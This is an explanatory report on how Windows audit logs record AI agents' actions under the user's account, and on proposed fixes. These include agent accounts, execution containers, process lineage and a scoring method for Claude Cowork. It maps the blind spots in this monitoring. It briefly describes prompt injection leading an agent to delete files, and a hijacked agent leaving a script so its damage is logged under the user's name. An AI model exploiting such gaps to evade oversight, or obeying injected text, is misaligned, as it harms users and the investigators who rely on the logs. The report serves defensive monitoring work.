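# Telling AI agents' actions from people's in operating-system audit logs

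## How an operating system records who did what, and why agents are missing from the record

An audit trail is an operating system's time-ordered record of who did what to which file, program or network address. Companies use it to investigate break-ins or find out who deleted a document. In this record, "who" means the account somebody logged in with.

For most of the history of desktop computing, recording the account behind each action was enough, because the person logged in was usually the person at the keyboard. It is no longer enough when people use AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files or clicking in apps. It usually runs under the account of the person it works for, so the audit log records everything the agent does under that person's name. The problem is easiest to follow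 in Windows, whose records Microsoft documents field by field. macOS and Linux keep similar records with different fields.

### Subject, action, object

Researchers who reconstruct computer attacks reduce the log to a simple form. *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2025) defines each event as a triple ⟨s, a, o⟩, in which a subject s performs an action a on an object o. For example, a process (a running program) writes to a file or connects to an address. The triples form a directed graph whose nodes are the processes, files and addresses and whose edges are the timestamped events. An investigator starts from one suspicious node and follows the edges backwards to causes and forwards to effects.

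The kinds of entity that Dai and colleagues list are processes, files, sockets (the endpoints of network connections), websites and IP addresses. People are not on the list. Windows comes closer to recording a person. Most of its security events have one block of fields for the account and another for the process, so they identify the actor both by account name and by program name. Readers of a log tend to take the account name for a human being, but an agent, if it appears at all, appears in the process fields.

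### From a login to a name in the log

An account represents what security engineers call a principal, the identity under which the system permits and records an action. Microsoft's *1.1.1.1 Security Principal* gives a backup system and a network application as examples of programs that can be principals, so the design allows an agent to have its own identity. A desktop agent ordinarily uses the user's identity instead.

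Each Windows account has a name and a security identifier (SID), a unique value such as S-1-5-21-3457937927-2839227994-823803824-1104. The name can change, for instance when the account's owner marries, as Microsoft's *1.1.1.2 Accounts* notes. The SID is the most reliable identifier in the log because, according to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, Windows can never reuse one user's SID for another.

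Windows carries the SID from the login to the log in an access token, a data object that Microsoft's *Access tokens* describes in detail. When a person logs on with the right password, Windows produces a token containing the account's SID, its groups' SIDs, its privileges, and a separate SID for the logon session. (A session is a logged-in environment with its own desktop, input and running programs.) Every process that runs on the person's behalf receives a copy of the token. When one of those processes tries to open or delete a file, Windows uses the token to decide whether to allow it, and the audit record includes the account's SID.

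Suppose a person logs on and opens an agent's app from the desktop. The app starts PowerShell, the Windows command shell, and PowerShell deletes a file. The desktop, the app and the shell all hold copies of the same token, and Windows never checks who decided to delete the file. *Security principals*, a Microsoft text on Windows 2000, says the security system "cannot tell the difference" between logged-in users and running processes. A program can start another under a different account instead of passing on its own token, and a thread inside a server can temporarily take on a client's identity, which Windows calls impersonation. But developers have to build software to do this, and an agent that simply starts in the user's session gets the user's token.

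### Four Windows records

Windows numbers its security events by type. Four of them cover most of what an investigator wants to know about an agent.

| Event | Windows writes it when | Fields that identify the actor | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4624 | a logon creates a session | SID, account name, Logon ID, logon type | On, for success and failure |
| 4688 | a process starts | SID and Logon ID of the creator; paths of the new process and of the process that started it | Not configured |
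| 4663 | a process uses an access right on a file or other object | SID, account name, Logon ID, process ID, program path | No default; the file also needs its own audit entry |
| 5156 | the Windows firewall layer permits a network connection | Process ID and program path | No default |

Event 4624 contains a Logon ID, a number that reappears in later events from the same session, so an investigator can gather everything recorded between logon and logoff. It also has a logon type. Type 2 means that the user logged on at the machine itself, and type 10 means that the user connected through Remote Desktop. Type 4, "batch", covers processes that run for a user without the user's direct intervention. A desktop agent does not trigger type 4, even though the description seems to fit, because the agent starts inside a session that the person has already opened, and that session keeps its original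 type.

Process-creation events are the most useful records for identifying agents because they show which program started another. According to Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created*, the event gives the path of the new program and, since Windows 10, the path of the program that started it. It also has fields for a creator account and a target account, the second for cases in which the new process runs under a different logon from its creator. When an agent runs in the user's own session, there is only the user's account to record. The command-line field, which would show what the agent told the shell to do, is empty by default. An administrator can enable it through a separate policy, but Microsoft's *Command line process auditing* warns that the log then stores every command in plain text.

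Windows records file access as event 4663. According to Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*, this event shows that a program used its access, whereas event 4656 shows only that the program requested it. Deletion appears as the access right DELETE (0x10000). Windows writes event 4663 only if the file has a matching entry in its system access control list, the part of its security settings that determines which uses to audit.

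The network record contains the least information about identity. Microsoft's *5156(S): The Windows Filtering Platform has permitted a connection* lists fields for the process ID, the program's path, the addresses and the ports, but none for the local user. To link a connection to a person, an investigator has to use the process ID to find the 4688 event that recorded the process's creation. This needs some care, because a process ID can be reused after the process ends.

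These records exist only if the computer is set to keep them. Microsoft's *Audit policy recommendations* lists logon auditing as on by default in Windows, but leaves the default blank for process creation, file access and permitted connections. Microsoft's *Audit Process Creation* likewise gives the default as "Not configured". A Windows computer with default settings will therefore record that someone logged on but not that a file was later deleted, whether a person or an agent deleted it. Microsoft's baseline advice is for companies to audit successful process creation. It makes no general recommendation for file access, and Microsoft's *Audit Filtering Platform Connection* suggests recording successful connections only on high-value machines whose traffic with untrusted addresses needs monitoring.

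### Three routes from an agent to a file

The log's contents also depend on how the agent acts. An agent can run its own commands by starting a shell or a script, and that process touches the file. It can also work an ordinary app as a person would, by reading the screen and sending mouse movements and keystrokes. Or it can use a connector, which sends requests from the agent's software directly to an app or an online service such as Google Drive.

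Commercial agents combine these routes. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) introduced screen control in March 2026, as a research preview, for Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, and Claude Code, its programming agent. Both could already use connectors; the new feature let them open files, run developer tools and, where no connector existed, point and click. According to Anthropic's help page, Cowork tries connectors first, then a browser, then the screen. The browser may be the one built into Anthropic's desktop app or the user's own copy of Chrome. This matters for the log because, in the second case, Chrome makes the connection. The user never has to choose a route and may not know which one the agent took.

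Screen control causes the most trouble for attribution. When Cowork opens Word and edits a document, Windows records the program as winword.exe, not claude.exe, according to Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026). This is a mediated action, meaning that the agent causes it but an ordinary app performs it. The same consultancy says the agent's own commands can also be complicated to trace, because Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and a service on the real computer connects the two. An investigator who expects the record to lead directly from the agent's app to a shell to a file may find that service in between.

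### The deleted contract

In this example, Ana asks an agent on her work laptop to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes a signed lease that was in it. Her employer has turned on auditing for the folder and for process creation, which is more than Windows audits by default. The table shows what Windows would record if Ana deleted the lease herself in File Explorer, if the agent deleted it with a PowerShell command, and if the agent deleted it by clicking in File Explorer. The values are illustrative, and the field names follow Microsoft's documentation.

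| Field | Ana, in File Explorer | Agent, by command | Agent, through File Explorer | Does it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security ID (4663) | Ana's SID | Ana's SID | Ana's SID | No |
| Account Name (4663) | ana | ana | ana | No |
| Logon ID (4663) | 0x4a5af0 | 0x4a5af0 | 0x4a5af0 | No |
| Object Name (4663) | C:\Contracts\lease.pdf | C:\Contracts\lease.pdf | C:\Contracts\lease.pdf | No |
| Accesses (4663) | DELETE | DELETE | DELETE | No |
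| Process ID (4663) | 0xe74 | 0x1f2c | 0xe74 | Only for the command |
| Process Name (4663) | explorer.exe | powershell.exe | explorer.exe | Only for the command |
| Creator Process Name (4688) | userinit.exe | agent.exe | userinit.exe | Only for the command |

Every field that describes the account is the same in all three columns. When the agent runs a command, the process fields differ, but the program name alone is weak evidence, because Ana could have typed the same command into PowerShell and the deletion record would again contain powershell.exe. The creator process in event 4688 distinguishes the two cases, but Windows does not log that event by default. The creator process is the agent's app if the agent ran the command, and the desktop or a terminal window if Ana did.

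Every field in the third column matches the first. File Explorer was already running when the agent began to click, because userinit.exe, the Windows program that starts the desktop, had launched it at logon. The deletion therefore created no new process to trace. An investigator might still find that the agent's app was running at the time, but that would be circumstantial evidence, since Ana could have deleted the lease by hand while the agent was busy with something else.

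If the lease is in an online document store and the agent deletes it through a connector, Ana's laptop may have no record of the deletion. At best, it has a 5156 event that records the agent's program and the service's address, but not the file or the action. If the request came from the agent company's servers, the laptop won't have that event either. The deletion should appear in the online service's log, under whatever identity the connector used there.

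### Which program, which agent, whose instruction

To learn who deleted the lease, Ana's employer has to find out which program acted, which agent (if any) controlled it, and whose instruction the agent followed.

Windows is good at recording which program acted, provided that auditing is on and the action took place on the computer. The record can tie an action to an agent only when the chain of processes leads back to that agent, so it can't do this for actions carried out through File Explorer or Word. Even a clear trail to agent.exe identifies the product, but not the task or conversation that led to the deletion.

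None of the four events has a field for instructions. Ana asked for a tidy folder, and whether that covers throwing out a lease depends on what she wrote and how the agent interpreted it. She may have told it to delete everything older than a year, or the agent may have misjudged the file. A document in the folder may also have contained text that the agent wrongly treated as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. These cases can leave identical records on the laptop.

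Security Risk Advisors distinguish three possibilities: the human did it, the AI did it, or the human told the AI to do it. They note that when a log can't show which of these happened, either the user or the agent can be wrongly blamed. An attacker who takes over an agent acts under the user's name, and a user who deleted a file can blame the agent.

### How many organisations can tell the difference

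The best-known figure on the subject comes from a survey report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) found that 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of humans. The report's own summary and the press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), both drop the word "very", which makes the claim stronger. The 68% includes everyone who did not choose the top answer, so a company that can tell agents from people fairly well most of the time would be included.

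The survey collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for it and helped write the questions. The respondents gave their own assessments and were not tested on whether they could identify an agent's actions in a log. The survey also covers much more than desktops. Only 34% reported agents that interact with endpoints or devices, compared with 56% for internal applications and programming interfaces.

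Still, the details fit the mechanism. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 43% of respondents said it uses a shared or generic service account, 36% said it has a dedicated identity, and 31% said it operates under a human user's identity. Respondents could give several answers. The headline finding is harder to reconcile with the 69% who agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. Perhaps many of them can work out what happened by piecing together several logs when they have to, but can't tell agents from people at a glance. Baron also asked who is held responsible when an agent does something undesired. Only 6% chose the person who set it going, so in most of these organisations the person named in a log like Ana's would not be the one held responsible.

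There are four main views on how to repair the record. The first is to give each agent its own operating-system account, so that the account fields distinguish it from the person. The second is to leave the accounts alone and infer the agent from security telemetry, the detailed process, file and network data that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software collects for investigators. The third is to use the agent's own logs, because, supporters argue, the agent's software is the only place where the request and the resulting action appear together. The fourth and most demanding is to record the whole chain from person to agent to action, including a delegation record that names the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it.

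## The view that each agent should have its own account

The most direct fix is to give the agent its own account instead of having it use the person's. Windows already distinguishes between two people who share a computer, because each logs on with their own account. If Ana's agent also had an account, the account fields would differ between her actions and the agent's, and her employer could tell which of them deleted the lease by reading one line of the log.

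Microsoft is the chief supporter of this view. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for Windows users, lists "non-repudiation" first among the company's goals for agents, meaning that all of an agent's actions should be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". In security engineering, non-repudiation usually means that someone who did something can't credibly deny it. Microsoft's definition is weaker, since it only requires the record to distinguish the agent from the user. On a desktop, though, this would prevent a user from blaming the agent for a file she deleted, and anyone else from blaming her for a file the agent deleted.

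### The case for a separate account

Windows takes the account fields from the token, so an agent with its own ordinary account can't choose the name under which its deletions appear. An investigator can find the agent's actions by searching the log for its SID, without a list of known agent programs or a theory about which program started which. This works as well for an agent that nobody on the security team has heard of as for a well-known one, provided somebody gave it an account.

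Windows checks the same SID that appears in the log before it opens a file, so a company that can recognise the agent can also deny it access to files. This is much harder with a shared account, because by default Ana's agent can open whatever she can. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares giving an agent access to files with sharing them with family or coworkers who use the same device. Ana's employer could choose not to share the contracts folder with the agent, and would then not need to investigate whether the agent had emptied it.

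A separate account does not, however, turn on file auditing. Microsoft's goal therefore requires both a separate account, to make an agent's actions distinguishable, and an audit policy that makes them observable. The account does reduce the amount of logging needed, because each audit entry on a file specifies whose access Windows should record. The employer could log all of the agent's file access without also logging all of Ana's. Microsoft (2025) told administrators in November of that year that they would be able to observe what agents did through such accounts with the account and event-log tools they already knew.

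The best argument for separate accounts is that they can identify actions an agent takes through another app, such as clicks in Word or File Explorer. The process fields don't show whether an agent or a person took these actions, but a separate account would if the app itself ran under it. Microsoft designed its first version to work this way.

### The agent account and workspace of October 2025

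On 16 October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for local files, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's apps. It came with two additions to Windows 11. The first was the agent account, a separate standard account (one without administrator rights) that the agent uses when acting for somebody. The second was the agent workspace, a contained environment with its own desktop, which limits what the agent can see of the person's desktop.

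In the first preview, the workspace ran in a separate Windows session so Ana and the agent could work at the same time without competing for the mouse. Windows can therefore treat the agent as another user. According to Microsoft's list of known issues, a person who tries to shut down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation may get a warning that someone else is still using the PC and could lose unsaved work.

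None of this exists on a computer until an administrator turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default and applies to everyone who uses the device. Windows creates the agent account only when the workspace is enabled. The agent can then request read and write access to six folders in the person's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By December 2025, preview builds let people choose for each agent whether to always allow access to these folders, be asked every time, or never allow it. The rest of the profile stays mostly closed to the agent account, but it can open anything on the computer that is open to all users.

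Suppose the agent now has to correct a date in a lease. It opens Word in its workspace, and Windows starts a copy of winword.exe there. According to Microsoft, the applications that Copilot Actions operates run under the agent account, not the logged-on person's account, so this copy of Word runs with the agent's token. When Word saves the file, event 4663, which records file access, should therefore contain the agent's SID. The table uses illustrative values to show what should change in the log if the employer audits the folder.

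| Field in event 4663 | Ana edits in Word | Agent edits in Word on Ana's desktop | Agent edits in Word in its workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security ID | Ana's SID | Ana's SID | Agent account's SID |
| Account Name | ana | ana | agent01 |
| Logon ID | 0x4a5af0 | 0x4a5af0 | 0x7c21d8 |
| Process Name | winword.exe | winword.exe | winword.exe |

The program name still doesn't show whether an agent or a person acted, but the investigator no longer needs it. It also doesn't matter whether the agent used a command, a script or a mouse click, as long as it did so inside its own session.

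### Process isolation and session isolation

In June 2026, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft presented a broader scheme called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a layer that runs an agent, or only the code an agent generates, inside a boundary. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network addresses the agent may use. MXC then picks a suitable container, and Windows enforces the policy while the agent works. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main types of container for the first preview, and they affect the log in opposite ways.

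Session isolation continues the 2025 design. The agent runs in its own Windows session, under a separate user account and apart from the person's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows gives it either a local ID or an identity from Entra, Microsoft's cloud service for managing accounts and sign-ins, and "attributes all activity from the container to that identity". A local ID is enough to distinguish Ana from her agent on one laptop, but her company can also manage an Entra identity centrally, along with its staff accounts.

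Microsoft limited the initial release to non-interactive sessions, which suit an agent that runs commands in the background. They are less clearly useful for an agent that edits a lease by clicking in Word, because that agent needs a desktop. Microsoft left additional capabilities to later releases.

Process isolation is lighter. It restricts the files and network addresses that a single process can reach, but it does so "within the user's environment". Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, because programmers wait for the result of each small change and won't tolerate a slow container. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, had adopted it by June.

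Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* explains that administrators can adjust the level of isolation to suit the agent's activity. When they choose a level, they also decide whose name goes into the log, though most will probably think of the choice as being about how much damage an agent could do.

### The name in the log under process isolation

Microsoft's June post describes activity as attributed to a separate identity only in its discussion of sessions. It does not state which name appears in the log under process isolation. That has to be inferred from how the container works, and all the evidence indicates that it is the person's account.

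Origin, a company that published an analysis of the MXC preview's code, found that the process container is usually an AppContainer, an existing Windows mechanism for restricting apps. Each AppContainer has a SID, which Microsoft calls a persistent unique identifier for that container. To let one container open a file, a developer adds the container's SID to the file's permissions. But the token holds this SID alongside the user's SID, so Ana's contained agent still runs as Ana, with an extra restriction.

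When such a process deletes a file it is allowed to delete, event 4663 should therefore contain Ana's SID, her account name and the Logon ID of her session. The container's SID would identify the agent better than any of these, but the event has no field for it. The inference is a little weaker for BaseContainer, a newer mechanism that the preview could select instead at run time, according to Origin. Still, Microsoft's developer page *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that a coding agent under the Windows controls "runs in the user's session", which is consistent with the inference.

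The record still has some use. In the June preview, the developer's software called a program named wxc-exec.exe, which set up the container and ran the command. With process auditing on, an investigator might find that program between the agent and the shell in the chain of process-creation events, and conclude that the command ran in a container. But this is a clue from process lineage, not a separate principal, and the account was supposed to make looking for such clues unnecessary.

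According to the notes that Microsoft published with the preview code, process isolation was also the default on Windows 11 and worked on an ordinary release. Session isolation was experimental and needed a special option and a pre-release build of Windows. Microsoft also warned in the notes against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary yet, because some of the policies were too permissive.

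The developers' page also mentions an option between the two types of isolation, in which an agent's processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". The agent could then stay in Ana's session, with her files and account, while Windows marked everything the agent started. If the tag appeared in the Security log, tagging might suit coding agents better than a second account. The page does not specify whether it does, and a tag on the agent's own processes might not cover a copy of Word that Ana had opened before the agent began to click in it.

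### What had shipped by December 2026

Microsoft made MXC generally available in October 2026. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, separates containment (limiting what an agent can do), identity (distinguishing its activity from a person's) and manageability. According to the announcement, MXC provides containment. For identity, Windows would "soon" enable Entra to help distinguish agent activity from user activity. A company that installed MXC in October therefore had a supported way to restrict agents, but could not assume that it could now distinguish their actions from people's in its logs.

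Microsoft returned to the subject on 17 November at Ignite, its conference for business customers. One of its posts that day, "Windows security at Ignite 2026", covered much more than agents. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, reports that the company made a new platform for endpoint security software generally available and put a feature for checking a computer's basic protections into preview. Noureen also writes that Microsoft is positioning MXC as a framework for governing agents, and that companies will need stronger identity management of their own.

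In its announcement of Agent 365, a product for keeping track of a company's agents, Microsoft (2026) promised "agent-specific identity and risk controls" for local agents. With these, a security team could restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access. If the agent and the employee share one identity, the employer can lock out the agent only by locking out the employee too.

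Microsoft was more definite about agents that run in the cloud. It began giving Entra Agent IDs to agents from other companies' platforms, including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with the rollout due to finish in December. An agent ID is an entry in a company's Entra directory for software instead of a person. Microsoft says the ID has no credentials of its own. The company creates it from a template called a blueprint, which obtains access tokens for it. The IDs help administrators tell agents from people in the directory, but they don't by themselves change a laptop's audit log, because a cloud agent has no process on the laptop.

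It is unclear whether Windows connects a local agent's identity in the directory with its process on the machine. After Ignite, Microsoft's developer page still used the future tense: Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions". The page is undated and may have lagged behind the product, but together with the October announcement it suggests that Microsoft introduced controls and a clearer plan in November, and that the distinction it had promised for "soon" was not yet in general use.

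The table gives the last dated stage of each feature.

| Feature | Stage | Date | Identity in the Windows log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account and agent workspace | Preview, for Windows Insiders (people who test early versions) | Announced 16 October 2025; rolling out by 17 November 2025 | The agent's account |
| Choice of folder access for each agent | Preview | By December 2025 | The agent's account |
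| Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent a separate PC in the cloud | Shipped | By 2 June 2026 | The agent's identity, on the cloud PC only |
| MXC as a whole | Shipped | Preview June 2026; generally available October 2026 | The person's account under process isolation, by inference |
| MXC session isolation | Experimental | June 2026 | The agent's local or Entra-backed identity |
| Entra Agent ID for agents on other companies' cloud platforms | Preview | 17 November 2026 | None on the person's computer |
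| Entra's help in telling agent from user activity on Windows | Announced | "Soon" in October 2026 | Not specified |
| Agent-specific identity and risk controls for local agents | Announced | 17 November 2026 | Not specified |

MXC became generally available in October, but some container types may still have been experimental, so it is safer to rely on the June entry for session isolation. A company that wanted complete separation in a finished product could use Windows 365 for Agents, which gives the agent its own computer. Microsoft says each of these machines is registered from the first day with Entra and with Intune, its device-management service. This works for jobs whose files are already online, but not for one that needs a folder on Ana's laptop.

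### Apps and sign-ins that belong to the person

Even when the agent has its own account, much of what it needs to be useful is in Ana's. A second Windows account starts with a fresh profile. Ana's browser cookies, saved passwords and app settings are in parts of her profile outside the six folders, as are the access keys a programmer uses to publish code. By default, the agent in its workspace also gets only the apps installed for all users. It may be able to open Word, but not Ana's mailbox.

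Ana can solve this by signing the agent in to the online service with her own account. The laptop's log then shows the agent's account, but the service may record Ana as the person who deleted the lease. The two records would contradict each other, and the investigator would have to know which one to believe. The separate Windows account would have achieved very little for a document kept online.

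The alternative is to give the agent a user account online as well, and Microsoft has built this kind of account. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* describes how a blueprint acts as an agent identity, which in turn acts as an agent's user account. Only one agent identity can use a given account, so the account name in a service's log would identify a single agent. This suits an agent that works like a colleague, with its own tasks and documents, but it is awkward for an assistant that answers Ana's email, because somebody would have to share Ana's mailbox and every relevant document library with the agent. Services outside Microsoft's system would also need their own arrangements.

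The trouble with sign-ins probably also explains why process isolation exists. A coding agent is convenient because it can use the programmer's existing tools, settings and keys. The more completely Windows separates the two accounts, the more of that setup someone has to recreate by hand for the agent.

### Shared folders and shared control

An agent that works for a person has to exchange files with that person, and separate accounts do least to distinguish their actions in those files. Windows can log each access to a shared folder under the right account, but it does not log what changed inside a file. Suppose an agent alters a clause in a lease, and Ana, the person it works for, afterwards corrects a spelling mistake in the same document. The log shows a write by the agent and then a write by Ana. If Ana's employer later finds the wrong clause, the employer would need an earlier version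 of the document to tell which write introduced it.

Programs can cross the boundary too. The agent has write access to Downloads, so it can save a script there. If Ana double-clicks the script the next morning, Windows runs it in her session with her token, and the log lists its deletions under her name. The log is accurate, since Ana did start the script, but she may not have known what it contained. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection would have a reason to prefer this route, because the damage would look like Ana's and the script would have her wider access.

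The log can also attribute a person's actions to the agent. Microsoft lets people watch the agent's progress and take control in the workspace at any time, which is a sensible safety measure, but the apps in that workspace run with the agent's token. If Ana took over and deleted a file there herself, the log would presumably show the agent's account. A dishonest employee could use this to disguise their own actions. To prevent this, Windows would have to record each time control passed between the agent and the person.

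All three cases have the same cause. An account identifies the session in which an action happened, which is a good indication of who took it only while the person and the agent stay in their own sessions.

### Leftover profiles

Microsoft's list of known issues from late 2025 includes a fault that is relevant to the evidence. On some computers at companies that used a particular Intune feature, Windows failed to remove profiles it had created for agent accounts after the Copilot Actions conversation or the app had closed. These profiles remained in the folder that holds human users' profiles, usually under names ending in an underscore and a dollar sign. Microsoft said it was working on a fix.

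This bug is minor, but it shows that agent accounts, unlike employees' accounts, can be short-lived, and an investigation may begin months after the agent has finished. An investigator can tell from a leftover profile that some agent ran, but not necessarily what its task was. Deleting the account itself is worse because the old events still contain its SID and name, but nothing on the computer shows whose agent it was. Windows doesn't reuse SIDs, so the entry can't be confused with a later agent's. The company still needs its own list of which account belonged to which agent, whom the agent worked for, and between which dates. Without that list, a separate account would replace Ana's name in the log with "agent01" without showing that the agent worked for her.

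### Agents that never get an account

The strongest objection to the view, at least for now, is that it covers only the agents that take part. An agent that Ana downloads and starts from her desktop receives her token, like any other program. Microsoft's 2025 principles require a trusted signature from agents that integrate with Windows, but an agent can run on Windows without integrating with it. MXC, as Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* points out, is a kit for developers rather than a product that a company buys, so a developer has to decide to use it.

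By June 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, could use MXC on Windows, and OpenAI was working with Microsoft on combining it with Codex, its coding agent. But an agent can use MXC without having its own account. A coding agent that follows Microsoft's advice will choose process isolation, and its actions will then probably appear under the programmer's name. So the view fails for well-behaved agents that use MXC as intended, as well as for obscure or malicious ones that avoid it.

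Companies have some power to close the gap. Microsoft says they can use Intune to require MXC isolation, and ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that administrators can now find 60 types of local agent and restrict those they haven't approved. An employer that required session isolation and blocked every agent that couldn't work that way would come close to Microsoft's goal for actions on the laptop itself, but its programmers would have to give up the arrangement Microsoft recommends to them. Home users have no administrator to enforce such a rule, and an employer that allows agents into its staff's own sessions has to identify them by something other than the account fields.

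## The view that agents can be identified from security telemetry

Most agents on desktops share their user's account. According to Microsoft, whose Defender for Endpoint is an EDR product, local agents run with user-level permissions. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, Shteinberg (2026) describes them as ordinary processes that give security teams little to investigate with. An employer can still check the computer's other records, including which program started which, what command it ran, which files it touched and where it connected.

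Security Risk Advisors make the best case for this approach. EDR software records what a process did regardless of which tool started it, so the agent's maker doesn't have to cooperate. It is also "an independent witness", whereas an agent's own logs come from the software under investigation. Most companies with a mature security programme already pay for EDR and know how to search it. An employer that discovers its staff have been using agents can search past records, provided it kept them, but it can't retroactively give those agents separate accounts.

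### From the agent to the deleted file

The main technique is process lineage, which means tracing which program started which, back to an agent. Suppose Ana's agent deletes the lease with a PowerShell command. When Ana opens the agent, the EDR software records a new process, agent.exe, and gives it a unique identifier. When the agent starts PowerShell, the software records another new process, its command line, and the identifier of agent.exe, which started it. When PowerShell deletes the lease, the software records the file's path and PowerShell's identifier.

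The investigator traces these records backward from the deletion to one particular run of PowerShell, then to agent.exe, and then to Ana's desktop. If Ana had typed the command herself, agent.exe would not appear in the chain.

Process IDs alone are not exact enough for these links because Windows reuses them. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) recommends using Defender's unique process identifier or, if that field is empty, the process ID combined with the process's start time.

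### Where the chain breaks

Lineage fails most often when the app is already open. If the agent deletes the lease by clicking in File Explorer, the chain of parent processes doesn't lead back to the agent. Lineage can also wrongly attribute Ana's edits to the agent if the agent starts Word and she then opens another document in the same running copy.

Background services also break the chain of parent processes. If an agent schedules a task to delete files at midnight, a Windows service starts the command, so the parent process is the service, not the agent. To trace the deletion to the agent, an investigator would have to find the earlier record of the agent creating the task.

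Virtual machines hide part of the chain of processes. Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine, and activity inside one can appear on the host computer under vmwp.exe, the Windows program that hosts it. The record shows that something in the virtual machine touched a file, but not which program did. Security Risk Advisors advises companies to turn on separate data collection inside WSL2, the Windows feature that runs Linux programs in a virtual machine, to cover agents running there.

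### A points system for Claude Cowork

Because lineage can't cover every case, Security Risk Advisors published a method in May 2026 that combines it with other clues. The method uses six Defender search queries written to identify Cowork activity. Each query looks for "seeds", which are processes that almost certainly belong to Cowork, and then gives other events points based on how closely they are connected to a seed. The total is limited to between 0 and 100 and places the event in one of five bands.

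| Band | Score | Main signals and their points | Advised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI, local | 90–100 | Program named claude.exe (35); Anthropic as the company name in the program's version information (30); Cowork markers in the command line (up to 35 each); the process is a seed (40), its child (25), grandchild (15) or great-grandchild (8) | Alert or label automatically |
| Direct AI, network | 80–100 | Connection to Anthropic's addresses (35); the same process also handled files (20) | Alert or label automatically |
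| AI-mediated | 50–79 | Claude read or edited the same file within 30 minutes (25); same SID and session as an active Claude session (15); folder within the scope set in Claude's command line (15) | Show to investigators, but don't alert |
| Weak / review | 30–49 | A few of the signals above | Keep for tuning the method |
| Background | Below 30 | Known updaters and services (−60); session 0, which Windows reserves for services (−50) | Suppress |

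Any event also earns 20 points if it happens within five minutes of a seed, 12 within 15 minutes and 5 within 45. PowerShell commands that descend from Claude earn extra points if they look suspicious, such as 30 for an encoded command and 15 for a hidden window. These traits are useful warnings of an attack but odd evidence of authorship, since the lineage has already connected the command to Claude.

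The published formula doesn't quite match the bands. It labels any event that scores 90 or more as local, even if the action took place over the network. An event that scores 85 without a network signal counts as AI-mediated, although that band is supposed to end at 79. The examples below follow the formula.

The deductions may put agents that work through services in the background band. A midnight task running in session 0 loses 50 points. The virtual machine's host program also loses 50 points if it runs in session 0, though it gains 20 if the file is in a folder Cowork has permission to use. Security Risk Advisors defend the large deductions by saying that the false positive rate was "ugly" without them.

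### Scoring the lease

In these invented events, Ana has given Cowork access to her contracts folder and asked it to check the dates in a lease. Claude has just read the file, and Word is already open. In the first event, Claude's own program deletes the lease. In the second, Claude changes a date by controlling Word through the screen. In the third, Ana notices that the rent is wrong and corrects it in Word herself, at the moment Claude would have made its edit.

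| Signal | Claude's program deletes the lease | Claude edits it in Word | Ana edits it in Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is claude.exe | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Company name in the version information is Anthropic | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Program is in Anthropic's install folder | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Process is a seed | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Within five minutes of a seed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude read the same file within 30 minutes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
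| Same SID and session as Claude | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Folder is in Claude's scope | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 195, capped at 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Band | Direct AI, local | AI-mediated | AI-mediated |

The deletion is an easy case because the first four signals alone would put it in the top band, and Ana would be very unlikely to produce those signals by accident. The two edits are indistinguishable because every signal that contributes to their scores describes the file, the session or the time, all of which are the same for Ana and Claude.

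Security Risk Advisors acknowledge that a person could open a file Claude had read, in the same session and within 30 minutes, and that the method would correctly grade the event as AI-mediated instead of direct. That grade doesn't overstate confidence, but they also suggest reporting events in this band with the sentence "the user appears to have used Cowork to do X," which would be false for Ana's correction of the rent.

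People give agents access to the files they are working on, so a person and an agent will often edit the same documents within the same half hour. The weights give some protection against misattribution as the time since the agent's last action grows. If Claude last acted 20 minutes before Ana's edit, when it read the lease, her edit scores 45 and falls in the weak band. But if the folder is in Claude's scope, her edit scores 60 and counts as AI-mediated again.

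Adding up the points also hides differences in the quality of the evidence. Suppose Claude starts PowerShell, which deletes a lease that Claude has not read. The command earns 25 points as the seed's child, 20 for timing, 15 for the session and 15 for the folder, for a total of 75. Ana's own edit also scored 75, even though an unbroken chain of processes is much stronger evidence than a coincidence of time and place. An investigator should check which signals produced a score before relying on it.

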